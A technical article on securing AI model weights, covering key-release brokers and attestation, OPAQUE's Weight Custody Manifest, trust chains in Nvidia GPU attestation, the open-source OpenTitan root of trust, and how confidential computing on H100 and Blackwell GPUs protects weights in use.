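Where the TEE decrypts the weights depends on the accelerator. In one design, the key goes straight to the accelerator, and the CPU only passes along data it cannot read. In the other, a TEE on the CPU decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them for the accelerator, so both chips need protection. Corvex (2026), which sells AI infrastructure, advertises a service of the first kind, in which the weights never appear unencrypted in the server's main memory. Its system still uses Intel's CPU isolation and checks the host before releasing a key.

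The broker becomes an obvious target, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to put it. A cloud provider's key service is the most convenient, but the provider controls the machines it runs on, and an intruder with the model owner's administrator account could rewrite the access policy and decrypt the weights without any attestation. A broker on the owner's machine avoids that problem, but the owner then has to write code that validates attestations, which is hard to do correctly. Running the broker inside the same TEE as the model keeps the key inside protected hardware. The research organization RAND effectively requires this for models that must withstand the most capable attackers, including states. This arrangement is awkward in practice because some TEEs have no permanent storage for a key.

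The broker also needs a list of approved software. The program in the TEE has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so a malicious or careless program could leak them. A measurement identifies the program but doesn't show that it is safe, so somebody has to read the source code and confirm that the finished program was built from it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the code independently and gets an identical file. This guards against a supply-chain attack on the build server, which an attacker could carry out without access to a chip factory.

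Old entries on the list are dangerous too. If the owner retires a version of the program because of a security flaw but forgets to remove it from the list, an attacker at the data center can run that version on genuine hardware, pass attestation and receive the key. The attacker can then use the flaw to extract the weights. The white paper calls this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack. For especially risky models, it suggests keeping the broker offline except when a TEE needs to load the weights, which would give an attacker fewer chances to request the key.

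The white paper gives a reference design and a list of risks, but it reports no test of a working system. The risks include someone planting a flaw in the TEE or accelerator at the vendor, or swapping hardware on its way to the data center. Attestation can expose some swaps, but none of the broker designs deals with a flaw planted inside the chip that signs the attestation.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

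In September 2026, the confidential computing company OPAQUE released a developer preview of the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for this kind of key release, with a Python software kit and a public test suite. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OPAQUE was responding to customers who insist on running valuable models on infrastructure they control, including clouds that must stay within one country. A contract can forbid these customers from copying the weights, but the model's builder has no technical means of enforcing it. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, said that the manifest "protects the model from the customer".

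The builder signs a set of conditions that the receiving hardware and software must meet. When a workload starts, it requests a single-use challenge from a key broker. The CPU's attestation, and the GPU's if the conditions require one, ties together the challenge, a measurement of the running workload and the key that will protect the broker's reply. The broker checks the certificates, signatures, revocation status and freshness. If these checks pass, it encrypts the decryption key for the model weights so that only that workload can open it.

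The builder can also withdraw access if conditions change. That can stop the broker from releasing the key again, but it cannot retrieve weights that somebody has already copied.

OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. Pogorelec lists the GPU and the servers separately, so it is unclear whether any single test covered a CPU and a GPU bound to each other. OPAQUE also says that two independent builds of its software kit produced identical output across 5,948 files, which is good evidence that others can reproduce the software but is not evidence about the hardware.

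The public demonstration tests much less than OPAQUE says it tested. It runs the broker and the workload in one ordinary Python process, so no hardware isolates the workload requesting the key from the broker holding it. The attestation evidence is synthetic and the decryption key is a placeholder. All 91 checks in the test suite pass, but they use made-up root certificates and skip cryptographic verification of the GPU. Running them confirms that the broker's logic works as written, for example that it refuses a request when it finds a mismatch. Checking whether a particular server would produce valid evidence requires a separate test on that server.

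Pogorelec also points out that a valid signature from a genuine chip looks the same as one from an attacker who has extracted the chip's key. Researchers have physically attacked confidential computing chips, and OPAQUE refers to their work but does not claim to have solved the problem.

### What the proof takes on trust

With attestation, the owner of the weights has to trust the companies that made the chips instead of the data center's operator. Each measurement depends on an earlier component having measured correctly, and this chain has to end somewhere. The Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Attestation Architecture* (2026), a draft for public review, says the chain ends in things no chip can check automatically, such as design reviews, audits of manufacturing and physical security. It says a trustworthy attestation mechanism "depends on trustworthy manufacturing and supply chain practices",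 which means attestation can't replace a trustworthy factory.

Intel is independent of the company that operates the server, and Secret Network Foundation's press release presents it as an independent judge with no operational stake in the workload. But Intel made the CPU it checks, and its service relies on Nvidia's verdict for the GPU. Nvidia designed the GPU, certified its identity and wrote the list of expected measurements. An outside firm could run the verifier, but it would still need Nvidia's certificates and expected values.

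The damage from a stolen signing key depends on the key's place in the chain. A thief with the key behind Nvidia's root certificate could create identities for any number of nonexistent GPUs. Revoking these identities one by one would be useless because the thief could always make more. Nvidia would have to get a new root certificate to every verifier. A thief with a provisioning key could do the same for the GPUs that the key covers. Nvidia could revoke that key's certificate, but every genuine GPU certified with it would then fail verification.

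The expected values need protecting too. If someone at the manufacturer signs a list that includes the hash of altered firmware, GPUs running that firmware will pass. A mistake in the list could have the same effect, or lock out GPUs that have nothing wrong with them.

The table shows how different devices would fare if the manufacturer's root key and expected values are sound.

| Device in the server | Result | Reason |
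|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit with no certified key | Fails | It cannot produce a signature that leads back to Nvidia's root |
| Genuine GPU with altered firmware | Fails | The measurements differ from the expected values |
| Genuine GPU with outdated official firmware | May pass | The old version can match its own file of expected values |
| Counterfeit with a secret copied during provisioning | Passes until Nvidia revokes that identity | Its signature is the same as the real GPU's |
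| Genuine GPU with altered circuits | Passes | Nothing in the report measures the circuits |

Nvidia describes GPU attestation as proof that the hardware "is genuine and running authentic NVIDIA firmware". Here, "genuine" means that the GPU holds a key that Nvidia certified. If someone alters the design files or the photomasks, the change happens before provisioning, so the factory gives the altered chip a secret and certificate like any other. The altered chip can then pass attestation with a real certificate, official firmware and matching measurements.

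The DICE standard has no step that would detect altered circuits. It measures code and configuration, and the Trusted Computing Group's draft says that values nobody can physically change on the device need not be measured. Changes to the DICE engine also don't affect the secrets it derives, so the standard says customers must trust the engine and its update process. Altering the engine's circuits would be especially serious, because they could then leak the device secret or report the expected hash for firmware that does not match it.

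## OpenTitan, an open-source root of trust

OpenTitan is a root of trust with a public design that anyone may read, change or pay a factory to make. Nvidia keeps the design of its security processors secret, so outsiders cannot read an H100's boot code or inspect the circuits that derive its keys. Google started OpenTitan with several partners, and lowRISC, a nonprofit company in Cambridge, England, maintains it. The first OpenTitan product is a small security chip that sits beside a computer's main processor. It doesn't run AI models, but related designs can go inside an accelerator.

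### From a Google project to a production chip

Google began shipping devices with off-the-shelf security chips in 2009. The vendors gave it little or no access to their source code, and by 2014 it had decided it needed its own design, according to Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025). Work on OpenTitan started in 2018, and Google announced the project in November 2019. According to OpenTitan's timeline, the first test manufacture took place in late 2023 and the first validated chips followed in February 2024. A year later Nuvoton, a Taiwanese chipmaker, began fabricating the production version.

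At that point Google expected the chip to be in Chromebook laptops by the end of 2025 and in its data centers soon afterwards. Chromebooks with the chip arrived in March 2026. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) gives "later this year" as the date for the data center deployment.

It is unclear whether that has happened. OpenTitan's timeline ends with the Chromebooks. *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust*, an undated article by Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute that tested the chip, says in one paragraph that the chip will "soon" be in Google's data centers and in another that it is already integrated into servers. Neither statement is good evidence that Google's AI servers start up under OpenTitan's control today.

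### What each part of the chip defends against

The production design, called Earl Grey, is a complete small computer with its own processor and memory. Its designers assumed that an attacker might have the chip in a laboratory. The attacker could then work out a secret by measuring the chip's power use, radio emissions or timing (a side-channel attack), or use a laser or electromagnetic pulse to cause an error the attacker can exploit (fault injection).

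The main processor, Ibex, uses the open RISC-V instruction set. OpenTitan's datasheet lists two cores running in lockstep, so both execute the same program while the hardware compares them. If a laser makes one core skip the instruction that rejects a bad signature, the two cores disagree and the chip can react. To resist side-channel attacks, Ibex can insert dummy instructions to vary when a given step happens, and it can make an operation take the same time whatever data it handles. The chip also scrambles its memories, so contents read with a probe are harder to use.

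A separate processor, the OpenTitan Big Number accelerator (OTBN), does the arithmetic for making and checking signatures, which involves numbers hundreds or thousands of bits long. It also protects keys from malicious software on Ibex. OpenTitan's *Introduction to OTBN* explains that Ibex can load a program into OTBN and start it, but cannot stop it or read OTBN's memory while it runs. After an error, Ibex gets only an error code. OTBN has no cache and does not predict which way a program will branch, because both of these common speed-ups can leak secrets through timing. It makes up some of the lost speed with specialized instructions, and can multiply two 256-bit numbers in 16 instructions, while similar code for an ordinary server processor takes about 80.

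The developers found a leak in their own code while measuring OTBN, and fixed it. Each elliptic-curve signature uses a fresh secret number, k, and their first program leaked how many zeros k began with. An attacker who learns a few bits of k for each of many signatures can often calculate the private key.

Outside researchers also proved mathematically that OTBN's program for checking RSA signatures calculates

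sᵉ mod n

where s is the signature and the pair (n, e) is the public key. Such a proof is especially valuable for code in a boot ROM. However, OpenTitan's *Root Keys in OTP (Earl Grey)* lists two other kinds of key for secure boot and no RSA keys, so the proof does not cover the signature checks described there.

The key manager derives the chip's keys in layers, as DICE does, and hides the root key from all software. It can send a derived key directly to OTBN or to the encryption circuit, so malicious firmware could use the key while running but could not copy it. The key manager stores each 256-bit key as two random-looking 256-bit shares that must be combined to recover it, so an attacker who measures only one share learns nothing about the key. It also fills its register with random bits before loading the root key, because a chip's power use depends on how many bits change and could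 otherwise reveal information about the key. According to OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* for the key manager, a fault causes it to overwrite every key with random values.

All these random values come from an analog circuit that samples an unpredictable physical process. An attacker who could predict its output could guess keys and time attacks to avoid the dummy instructions. Digital circuits around it run continuous health checks, which can catch a source that is stuck or badly biased, but not one that someone has replaced with a predictable sequence that looks random.

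The life-cycle controller addresses misuse of the connections that factories need for testing. It records the chip's state in memory that can only be written once, so a chip cannot return to an earlier state. OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle* defines these states:

| State | When the chip is in it | Debug and factory test access |
|---|---|---|
| RAW | Fresh from the fab | Neither |
| TEST_LOCKED | In transit between plants | Neither |
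| TEST_UNLOCKED | During factory tests | Both |
| DEV | During software development | Debug only |
| PROD | In normal use | Neither |
| PROD_END | In normal use, with no possibility of RMA | Neither |
| RMA | Returned to the manufacturer for diagnosis | Both |
| SCRAP | At the end of its life | Neither |

Unlocking a chip for testing requires a secret token, so someone who steals locked chips between two plants cannot turn them on without it. The token for leaving the RAW state is the same for every chip and could leak, but a chip in that state holds no secret identity yet, because the hardware prevents one from being stored until testing is over.

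A dishonest manufacturer might use the RMA state to get into a customer's chip. To prevent this, the hardware first erases everything the owner stored in flash. The life-cycle state is also an input to key derivation, so a chip in RMA cannot recreate the keys it had in PROD. The developers rejected a temporary way to debug chips in normal use because anyone with that access could take over the chip without its processor detecting it.

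When a circuit detects something that should never happen, such as corrupted data or an abnormal voltage, it signals the alert handler. The alert handler first notifies Ibex. If Ibex does not respond in time, perhaps because an attacker controls it, the alert handler can trigger a reset or the erasure of secrets without any software, according to OpenTitan's *Alert Handler Technical Specification*. The alert handler also tests the alarm wires at random intervals of a few microseconds, in case an attacker has cut them, and raises an alarm if one fails to respond.

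### Boot code and a change of owner

Earl Grey's boot ROM is only 32 kilobytes and checks a single program, called the ROM extension. OpenTitan's *Secure Boot* distinguishes the "silicon creator", who loads the first keys at manufacture, from the "silicon owner", who has the chip now. The creator signs the ROM extension, which then checks the owner's first program against the owner's keys. The owner decides what happens after that.

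Before it checks a signature, the ROM can read facts about the chip from the hardware, such as its serial number or life-cycle state, and include them in the hash:

digest = SHA-256(facts about this chip ‖ firmware image)

A manufacturer can therefore sign diagnostic firmware for one returned chip. If someone steals that firmware and loads it onto another chip, the different serial number changes the hash, which makes the signature invalid.

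OpenTitan's documents are less clear about a stolen signing key. The chip has several key slots, and according to the page on root keys, the status of each slot stays writable so that an update can revoke a key in chips already in use. *Secure Boot*, however, counts only chips made after the theft is discovered as protected.

The owner can change without the manufacturer's help. If a company sells a server to a second company, the transfer could go like this, following OpenTitan's draft protocol:

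1. The seller signs a command that unlocks the chip for one named buyer. The command includes a random number from the chip, so nobody can replay it later.
2. The server travels to the buyer, who writes its own public keys to the chip.
3. The buyer installs firmware signed with its own key and restarts the chip to test it.
4. If the firmware works, the buyer signs a second command, and the chip locks to its new owner.

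The seller could also unlock the chip so that anyone can claim it, but then a thief could claim it during delivery. After ownership transfer, the chip stops accepting the previous owner's signatures, so it will not run firmware that owner left behind.

This gives a buyer abroad some independence. The buyer decides which firmware its chips run and when to update it, whereas with the H100 it depends on Nvidia to sign the firmware. But the creator still signs the ROM extension, and no owner can change that.

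### Signatures that a quantum computer should not break

A boot ROM has to use the same signature algorithms for the life of the chip. A large quantum computer could break both RSA and elliptic-curve signatures by calculating the private key from the public one. OpenTitan's engineers therefore put a second algorithm, SLH-DSA, in the ROM alongside an elliptic-curve one. *Post-Quantum Secure Boot on OpenTitan*, the engineers' own account, says SLH-DSA has been there since the first Earl Grey samples. If a chip requires both signatures, an attacker has to forge both.

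SLH-DSA depends only on hash functions. In the simplest scheme of this kind, the signer picks two secret random numbers for each bit of the message, one for 0 and one for 1, and publishes their hashes. The signer then signs the message by revealing the number that matches each bit. Anyone can hash the revealed numbers and compare the results with the published hashes. A forger would have to find a number that produces a given hash, and quantum computers are not expected to do that fast enough to make forgery practical.

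Each set of secret numbers is safe for only one message. SLH-DSA gets around this by joining a vast number of refined versions of such keys in trees of hashes. The value at the top is the public key, which with its labels takes only 40 bytes of Earl Grey's permanent memory. The signature is nearly 8 kilobytes in the standard version that OpenTitan supports, compared with 64 bytes for the elliptic-curve signature. That size is tolerable for firmware that a chip checks once at start-up.

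Earl Grey 2, the next generation, is still in development. OpenTitan's datasheet for it lists a different algorithm for secure boot, ML-DSA. The security of ML-DSA depends on the difficulty of finding certain short distances in lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Google also plans to use lattice algorithms for attestation, where the chip has to produce signatures itself and SLH-DSA would be slow.

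Earl Grey 2 also checks an elliptic-curve signature, which would help if someone broke ML-DSA with an ordinary computer. It would not help much against a quantum attack on lattices, because a quantum computer large enough for that attack could probably break the elliptic-curve signature too. Hash-based signatures such as SLH-DSA would survive the attack because they do not depend on lattices. The design is unfinished, so its developers could still keep SLH-DSA as an option for the first boot check.

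### Beside the accelerator or inside it

Earl Grey is a separate chip, so a server maker can put it on the board next to any processor. It can be wired between the processor and the flash memory that holds the processor's start-up firmware, in a mode that passes traffic through. There it could guard the flash in the warehouse example against altered firmware. It could not monitor what happens inside a GPU once the GPU has started, and an attacker with access to the board could tamper with the wires between the two chips.

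Darjeeling is the version of OpenTitan meant to be built into a larger chip. It has much the same processor and cryptographic circuits as Earl Grey, but it exchanges messages with the rest of the chip through internal mailboxes and can hash data while copying it. The OpenTitan project suggests that it could also serve as the root of trust for one die in a multi-die package, such as a Blackwell GPU. Building the root of trust into the accelerator removes the exposed wires that would connect a separate chip to it on the board. But the root of trust is then made with the same masks in the same factory as the accelerator it is supposed to verify, whereas a separate chip can come from a different supplier.

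Darjeeling is less mature. *Unleashing OpenTitan's Potential* (June 2024) described it as announced but not fully implemented. The chip startup Rivos has since used it in production devices, which OpenTitan does not identify, but OpenTitan still warns that the design needs more verification.

Caliptra is another open root of trust for data center chips, and it goes inside the processor. The CHIPS Alliance, an open-source hardware group, publishes its specifications. Its designers combined new circuits with existing open-source ones, some of them modified, and Google confirms that parts developed for OpenTitan are being adapted for it. Most of the life-cycle states in the CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* have the same names as OpenTitan's. Unlike OpenTitan, Caliptra has a "Prod Debug Unlock" state that reopens debug access to a production chip, the feature OpenTitan's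 developers considered too dangerous. It makes faults in an expensive processor easier to diagnose, but the buyer has to ask who can authorize it.

Google's announcement doesn't name any accelerators that contain OpenTitan or Caliptra, and neither do OpenTitan's descriptions of Earl Grey and Darjeeling. The H100 uses Nvidia's own start-up processors, and the external controller on some of its boards is Microchip's. A buyer who wants an open root of trust in an accelerator should therefore ask the vendor which design and version the exact model contains, even if the server board has an OpenTitan chip.

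### Fraunhofer AISEC's laboratory tests

Physical attacks exploit how a finished chip behaves, while reading the design shows only what the circuit should do. Fraunhofer AISEC tested both engineering samples and production chips. Its staff exposed the silicon with chemicals and precision milling, then located the security-critical parts by the faint light that transistors emit when they switch. They recorded side-channel measurements and fired lasers and electromagnetic pulses at the chip. They targeted Ibex, OTBN, the memories and the encryption circuits, and assumed a very capable attacker with physical access to the chip.

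The institute mentions vulnerabilities and hardening measures in general terms but lists no individual flaw and doesn't say how many measurements or laser shots an attack would take. A second announcement, Fraunhofer AISEC's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)*, credits the work with "several hardening measures" and better tools that will benefit future chips. Chromebooks already sold can't receive changes to the circuits. The tests are good evidence that specialists attacked the real chip and that the designers acted on what they learned, but they don't show how much effort it would take to extract a key from the version on sale.

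Fraunhofer AISEC is also less independent than that title suggests. It has joined the OpenTitan coalition as a testing partner, and lowRISC supplied special firmware for the tests. This cooperation improves the testing, since the laboratory doesn't have to spend time locating the keys. OpenTitan publishes its catalog of attacks, so a laboratory with no ties to the project can repeat them. The institute's high-level certification covers its laboratory, not the chip.

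### What a buyer can check, and what comes from the factory

The best argument for an open design is that the public can check the circuit description for hidden functions. With a closed chip, an employee could add a few lines of logic and only colleagues would have a chance to notice. Researchers, customers and competitors can all read OpenTitan's design, and anyone can rerun its tests. Openness also lets people outside the company that sells the chip do work such as the RSA proof.

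It is unclear how many people actually review the code. The design and its tests total 446,000 lines of hardware code, and a carefully disguised flaw could pass for an ordinary mistake. The developers, rather than outside reviewers, found the leak in k through their own measurements. Reviewers also have to read the right version, because the main public branch now contains Earl Grey 2, while the chip on sale comes from an older release.

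The OpenTitan partners publish the chip's digital logic, tests and reference firmware. The analog random-number source and the flash memory depend on the manufacturing process, and OpenTitan's specification defines how the digital circuits connect to them but does not give their complete physical design. Google's description of the chip as having a "fully transparent design and origin" therefore overstates how transparent the design is. A buyer can read the health checks on the random numbers but may have to trust the manufacturer for the circuit that produces them.

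OpenTitan's plan for the factory, *Device Provisioning*, acknowledges some of these limits. The plan does not rely on the fab or the packaging and test company to keep secrets. A server in the test plant, with a tamper-resistant key store, signs each chip's certificate. The chip can generate its own secrets, so the plant's staff never see them. But the server must first verify that the chip is a real OpenTitan chip, and that check assumes that the fab and the packaging company do not collude. If they did, they might obtain a certificate for a device they made themselves. The public document does not give the details of the check.

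That plan protects secrets, but a fab could follow it fully and still add an extra part to the circuit. The altered chip would receive a valid certificate. The buyer can download the design, but the chip arrives from Nuvoton in a sealed package, and the only way to compare the two is to open a sample and image its circuits.

OpenTitan's open license would let a large buyer order the same design from factories in two countries, an option a closed chip does not offer. A saboteur would then need access to both factories to compromise every chip. Google mentions a choice of suppliers, and even making the chip oneself, as advantages of OpenTitan. So far, however, Nuvoton is the only manufacturer of Earl Grey on the project's timeline, and adding a second manufacturer would mean redoing the physical design and the laboratory tests for another process.

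## How confidential computing protects model weights during use

Once the model's owner releases the decryption key, a program in the customer's data center decrypts the weights and runs the model. While it does so, confidential computing keeps the hypervisor (the software that creates and runs virtual machines) out of the virtual machine and the GPU, and encrypts most of the data that passes between the two.

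### An attacker who runs the server

Nvidia designed its system for customers who distrust the host, meaning the software and devices on the server outside the confidential virtual machine. In the threat model that Gu and colleagues describe, the attacker may control the host's operating system, hypervisor and start-up firmware, and may record or change traffic between the CPU and the GPU. The attacker may also install other firmware on the GPU, reach it through the BMC, or remove it and attach it to a different virtual machine.

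Nvidia's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) says the system covers "basic physical attacks", such as a bus probe between the CPU and GPU, but not "sophisticated physical attacks". Gu and colleagues give the example of opening a chip's package to reach the HBM or the wiring inside, which would probably ruin the chip. Excluding such attacks is reasonable for a cloud customer but less reassuring for a buyer worried about the supply chain, because packaging workers handle the processor and the HBM before the package is sealed.

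The GPU relies on the CPU to isolate the virtual machine, using Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) or AMD's SEV-SNP. The trusted computing base (all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for the guarantee to hold) therefore includes the CPU, the GPU and its firmware, and everything that runs inside the virtual machine.

### From the disk to the GPU

A block of weights leaves the disk encrypted with the model's own key, so the host can deliver it to the virtual machine without being able to read it. Software in the virtual machine decrypts the block and writes it to private memory. An engine in the CPU encrypts it again on the way to the memory chips.

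The GPU cannot read that private memory either, so the driver encrypts the block for the GPU and puts it in what Nvidia calls a bounce buffer, a staging area in memory that the virtual machine, the host and the GPU can all access. One of the GPU's copy engines, which are circuits for moving data, then fetches the block over PCIe, the standard connection between a CPU and its add-on devices. The copy engine checks and decrypts the block and writes it to the compute protected region, which takes up most of the GPU's memory and is closed to the host.

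| Where the block is | Key that protects it | What encrypts and decrypts it |
|---|---|---|
| On disk and on its way to the virtual machine | The model's key, from the key broker | The owner's software encrypts, and software in the virtual machine decrypts |
| In the virtual machine's private memory | A temporary key that only this virtual machine has | An AES engine in the CPU's memory controller |
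| In the staging buffer and on PCIe | A session key for one copy engine, named `lce{x}_h2d_user` | The driver encrypts on the CPU, and the copy engine decrypts on the GPU |
| In the GPU's protected region | None on the H100 | Nothing, since access controls keep the host out |

The CPU also stops other devices from reading or writing the private memory. Eclypsium's researchers altered a model's weights through direct memory access from a DPU, and this restriction should prevent the same attack on any weights in private memory.

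The staging step for weights is partly an inference, because Nvidia's CUDA driver, which handles the weights, is closed software. Gu and colleagues replaced the driver's encryption library with a modified copy and recorded which keys the driver requested, but they call their account of the weights' route "reasoned speculation". Asad and Grunseid (2026) add some support in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They copied 8.25 gibibytes from a GPU back to the virtual machine and counted 17,505 decryption calls, which handled 8.44 gibibytes in total. At least in that direction, the driver evidently decrypts data in pieces of about 517 kilobytes, the size of a staging buffer.

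### Session keys and replayed messages

The driver and the GPU encrypt their traffic with AES-GCM, a method that hides a message and also shows whether anyone has changed it:

(C, T) = AES-GCM(K, IV, P)

P is the original data, K the key and C the encrypted data. T is a tag that the receiver recalculates and compares. The initialization vector, IV, is a 96-bit number that changes with every message, so sending the same data twice produces different encrypted data.

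The changing IV also prevents replay. Suppose an attacker records message 7 and delivers it again in place of message 8. The receiver keeps its own count and uses the IV for message 8, so the tag does not match and decryption fails.

The driver and the GPU need the same key, but the host carries all their messages. They agree on a key through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, run under a standard called SPDM. In its simplest form, the two sides publicly agree on a prime number p and a base g. The driver picks a secret number a and sends gᵃ mod p, while the GPU picks a secret number b and sends gᵇ mod p. Each raises the number it receives to the power of its own secret number, and both get gᵃᵇ mod p. With p = 23, g = 5, a = 6 and b = 15, they send 8 and 19, and both calculate 2. The host sees 8 and 19, but with numbers of realistic size it could not feasibly work out the result. The host could try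 to replace the numbers with its own, so the driver has to confirm that the other end holds the attested GPU's private key.

On the H100, the GPU System Processor (GSP) takes part in this exchange. Gu and colleagues found that the resulting master secret produces six keys for the GSP, six for the security processor SEC2 and 32 for the copy engines. Each of the eight copy engines has four keys because ordinary programs and the operating system's drivers use separate keys in each direction. The keys disappear when the virtual machine shuts down or the GPU resets, and the GPU wipes its protected memory before anyone else can use it. An operator who reassigns a GPU to another virtual machine should therefore find neither the weights nor the keys.

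Using one key for too long weakens the encryption, and repeating an IV with the same key is especially dangerous. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that Nvidia's software replaces keys automatically. However, release notes from the same month (Nvidia, 2025) listed key replacement as unsupported for single Blackwell GPUs and for groups of Hopper GPUs. Customers using Hopper groups had to restart the virtual machine to get new keys. If a copy engine in one of these groups runs out of IVs, the application crashes, which prevents an IV from being repeated. Anyone planning to run a model for months should check whether the current driver still has this limitation.

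### Direct access instead of a staging buffer

With the staging buffer, the CPU must encrypt everything in software and make an extra copy. Each kind of message also needs its own protection, so a programmer can leave one unprotected by mistake. Two newer standards could remove the need for the buffer. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) lets a confidential virtual machine check a device before admitting it to the machine's trusted boundary. Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) encrypts the PCIe connection in hardware. An admitted GPU can read private memory directly, while the IOMMU limits it to its assigned pages.

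This requires support from the CPU, the GPU and any PCIe switch between them. Nvidia says Blackwell GPUs support it with suitable firmware and drivers, but the software has been slow to arrive. Gu and colleagues report that Nvidia's version 590 driver still used staging buffers on both Hopper and Blackwell, and that Linux gained initial support for the encrypted link in February 2026. In June, Asad and Grunseid wrote that the support they needed for their B200 system had still not shipped.

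Direct access also requires more trust in the GPU. With a staging buffer, the CPU lets the GPU read only shared pages, so a GPU with a hardware trojan gets the weights but not the virtual machine's other secrets. With direct access, it could also read anything else in the private pages open to it, such as passwords or customers' files. A buyer who doubts the factory may therefore prefer the slower staging buffer, or at least want to limit how many private pages the GPU can read.

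### Probing an H100 from the host

Gu and colleagues tested how much an H100 hides from a hostile host. On a server with AMD processors, they assigned one GPU to a confidential virtual machine and tried to read the GPU's control registers from the host. These registers are small storage locations that hold the GPU's settings and status. They appear in a 16-megabyte address range, which the researchers read four bytes at a time, for about 4.2 million reads per scan.

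| Result of the read | Protection off | Protection on |
|---|---|---|
| A value other than zero | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
| Zero | About 11.8% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The zeros come from a firewall that Nvidia calls the BAR0 decoupler. Returning zero instead of an error makes it hard for an attacker to tell a protected register from an unused address. According to the researchers' slides, the decoupler hides 99.78% of the control registers, but this overstates the effect, since about 92% of the addresses returned no useful value even before the researchers switched protection on. A fairer measure is the drop in the number of fields that returned a value, from roughly 333,000 to 1,042, or 99.7%.

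Nobody outside Nvidia can say whether those 1,042 fields are harmless. Some registers have to stay readable so that the operator can manage the GPU, but Nvidia does not publish what most of them do. The scan only read registers, so it did not test whether the host could change a GPU's behavior by writing to one.

The researchers then examined six routes by which data travels between the virtual machine and the GPU.

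| Route | What it carries | What the host can see or alter |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GSP | Requests to manage the GPU, and the replies | Message headers and positions in the queue |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | Driver data, 8 to 4,096 bytes at a time | Timing that gives away the largest transfers |
| Memory faults | Reports of invalid memory access | A pointer that moves with each new report |
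| Unified virtual memory | Instructions for moving data between CPU and GPU memory | Queue pointers and completion signals of the channel that sets up the others |
| Memory scrubbing | Instructions to erase memory | The instructions, which are signed but readable, and the completion signals |
| CUDA | Weights, other user data and the programs that run on the GPU | Unknown, because the software is closed |

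The leak in the command route is the easiest to exploit. The driver encrypts the content of each command but leaves unencrypted a table of 129 memory addresses, the first of which is the table's own. An attacker on the host can therefore find the table by checking memory every 4,096 bytes for a number that equals its own address, then follow the table to every queue. The queue headers show when the driver sends commands and sometimes suggest which kind. The attacker could also change the queue positions to make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder commands, but could not insert forged ones.

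Hardware limitations cause some of the other leaks. SEC2 can decrypt but cannot encrypt, so the signals it sends when it finishes a task are unprotected. An attacker might forge a signal that SEC2 has erased some memory before it has done so.

The researchers do not report recovering any weights. Others had reconstructed neural networks from recordings of unencrypted memory and PCIe traffic, which encryption makes much harder. The remaining leaks mostly reveal what the GPU is doing and when. But the weights travel by the CUDA route, which the researchers could inspect least, so their results are weaker evidence about weights than about Nvidia's management traffic. The researchers reported the leaks to Nvidia and recommended encrypting the headers and disguising the timing.

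### Is the GPU's own memory encrypted?

Sources disagree about whether the weights stay encrypted in GPU memory. Asad and Grunseid say they do. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on preventing the theft of models from GPU memory, says that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs store the weights unencrypted in their high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and only control who may read them.

*CloakLM* is right about the H100, whose HBM Nvidia leaves unencrypted because it considers memory inside the package safe from common tools such as bus probes. The copy engines decrypt data when it enters the protected region and encrypt it when it leaves. Once a compute unit has used protected memory, the GPU blocks it from accessing unprotected memory, so a program cannot simply write the weights somewhere the host can read.

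The same is very probably true of the B200, though Nvidia never states this outright in its documents. In its release notes, Nvidia says that the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell GPU whose memory chips are outside the processor's package, encrypts its traffic to them. The B200 entry has no such statement. Nertney and Mandakolathur mention keys that "encrypt and decrypt the virtual machine and GPU memories", which could suggest that GPU memory is encrypted, but the data path they describe decrypts the weights before the GPU processes them. Asad and Grunseid, who studied performance and took the security as given, found no slowdown in memory access. That is the expected result if the memory is unencrypted, although fast encryption hardware could produce it too.

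Access controls are enough against a hostile hypervisor because the hypervisor can reach HBM only through the GPU. They would not stop a recording circuit hidden in an HBM stack or in the interposer, since the weights pass through both unencrypted. Encrypting the HBM would not protect the weights from a processor with altered circuits, because that processor would hold the key.

### From Hopper to Blackwell

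Many large models do not fit on one GPU, so software splits them across several. Nvidia's GPUs exchange data over fast links called NVLink, which pass through switches in an eight-GPU server. On Hopper, Nvidia's Protected PCIe mode assigns all eight GPUs and four switches to a single confidential virtual machine. It encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs but not traffic over NVLink.

A reply in the forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* confirmed that a physical attack could expose the NVLink traffic and described this as an "explicit tradeoff between performance and security". The attacker would need equipment that can decode Nvidia's proprietary signals and would probably have to modify the circuit board, which might disturb the connection enough for the user to notice. During normal use, the links mainly carry intermediate results, not the weights, but those results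 contain information about users' requests.

Blackwell has circuits that encrypt NVLink traffic at close to the link's full speed, according to *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, another thread on the forum. The software to use them came later, as Nvidia's August 2025 release supported only one Blackwell GPU per confidential virtual machine. A user later reported in the thread that eight B200s worked with encrypted links under the 590 driver, and Asad and Grunseid ran eight-GPU tests in 2026.

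| | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs in one confidential virtual machine | One, or all eight | One to eight |
| Traffic between CPU and GPU | Encrypted through staging buffers | The same, with direct encrypted access planned |
| NVLink traffic | Unencrypted | Encrypted in hardware |
| HBM | Unencrypted, with access controls | Very probably the same |

Encrypted links also let customers share a server. On the B300, a later Blackwell model, the operator can divide the GPUs into confidential groups of one, two, four or eight, as *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) describes. The host still manages the switches that connect the GPUs, so it could cut off a group, but it should not be able to read the group's traffic. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises a single protected domain of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs for the next generation, Vera Rubin.

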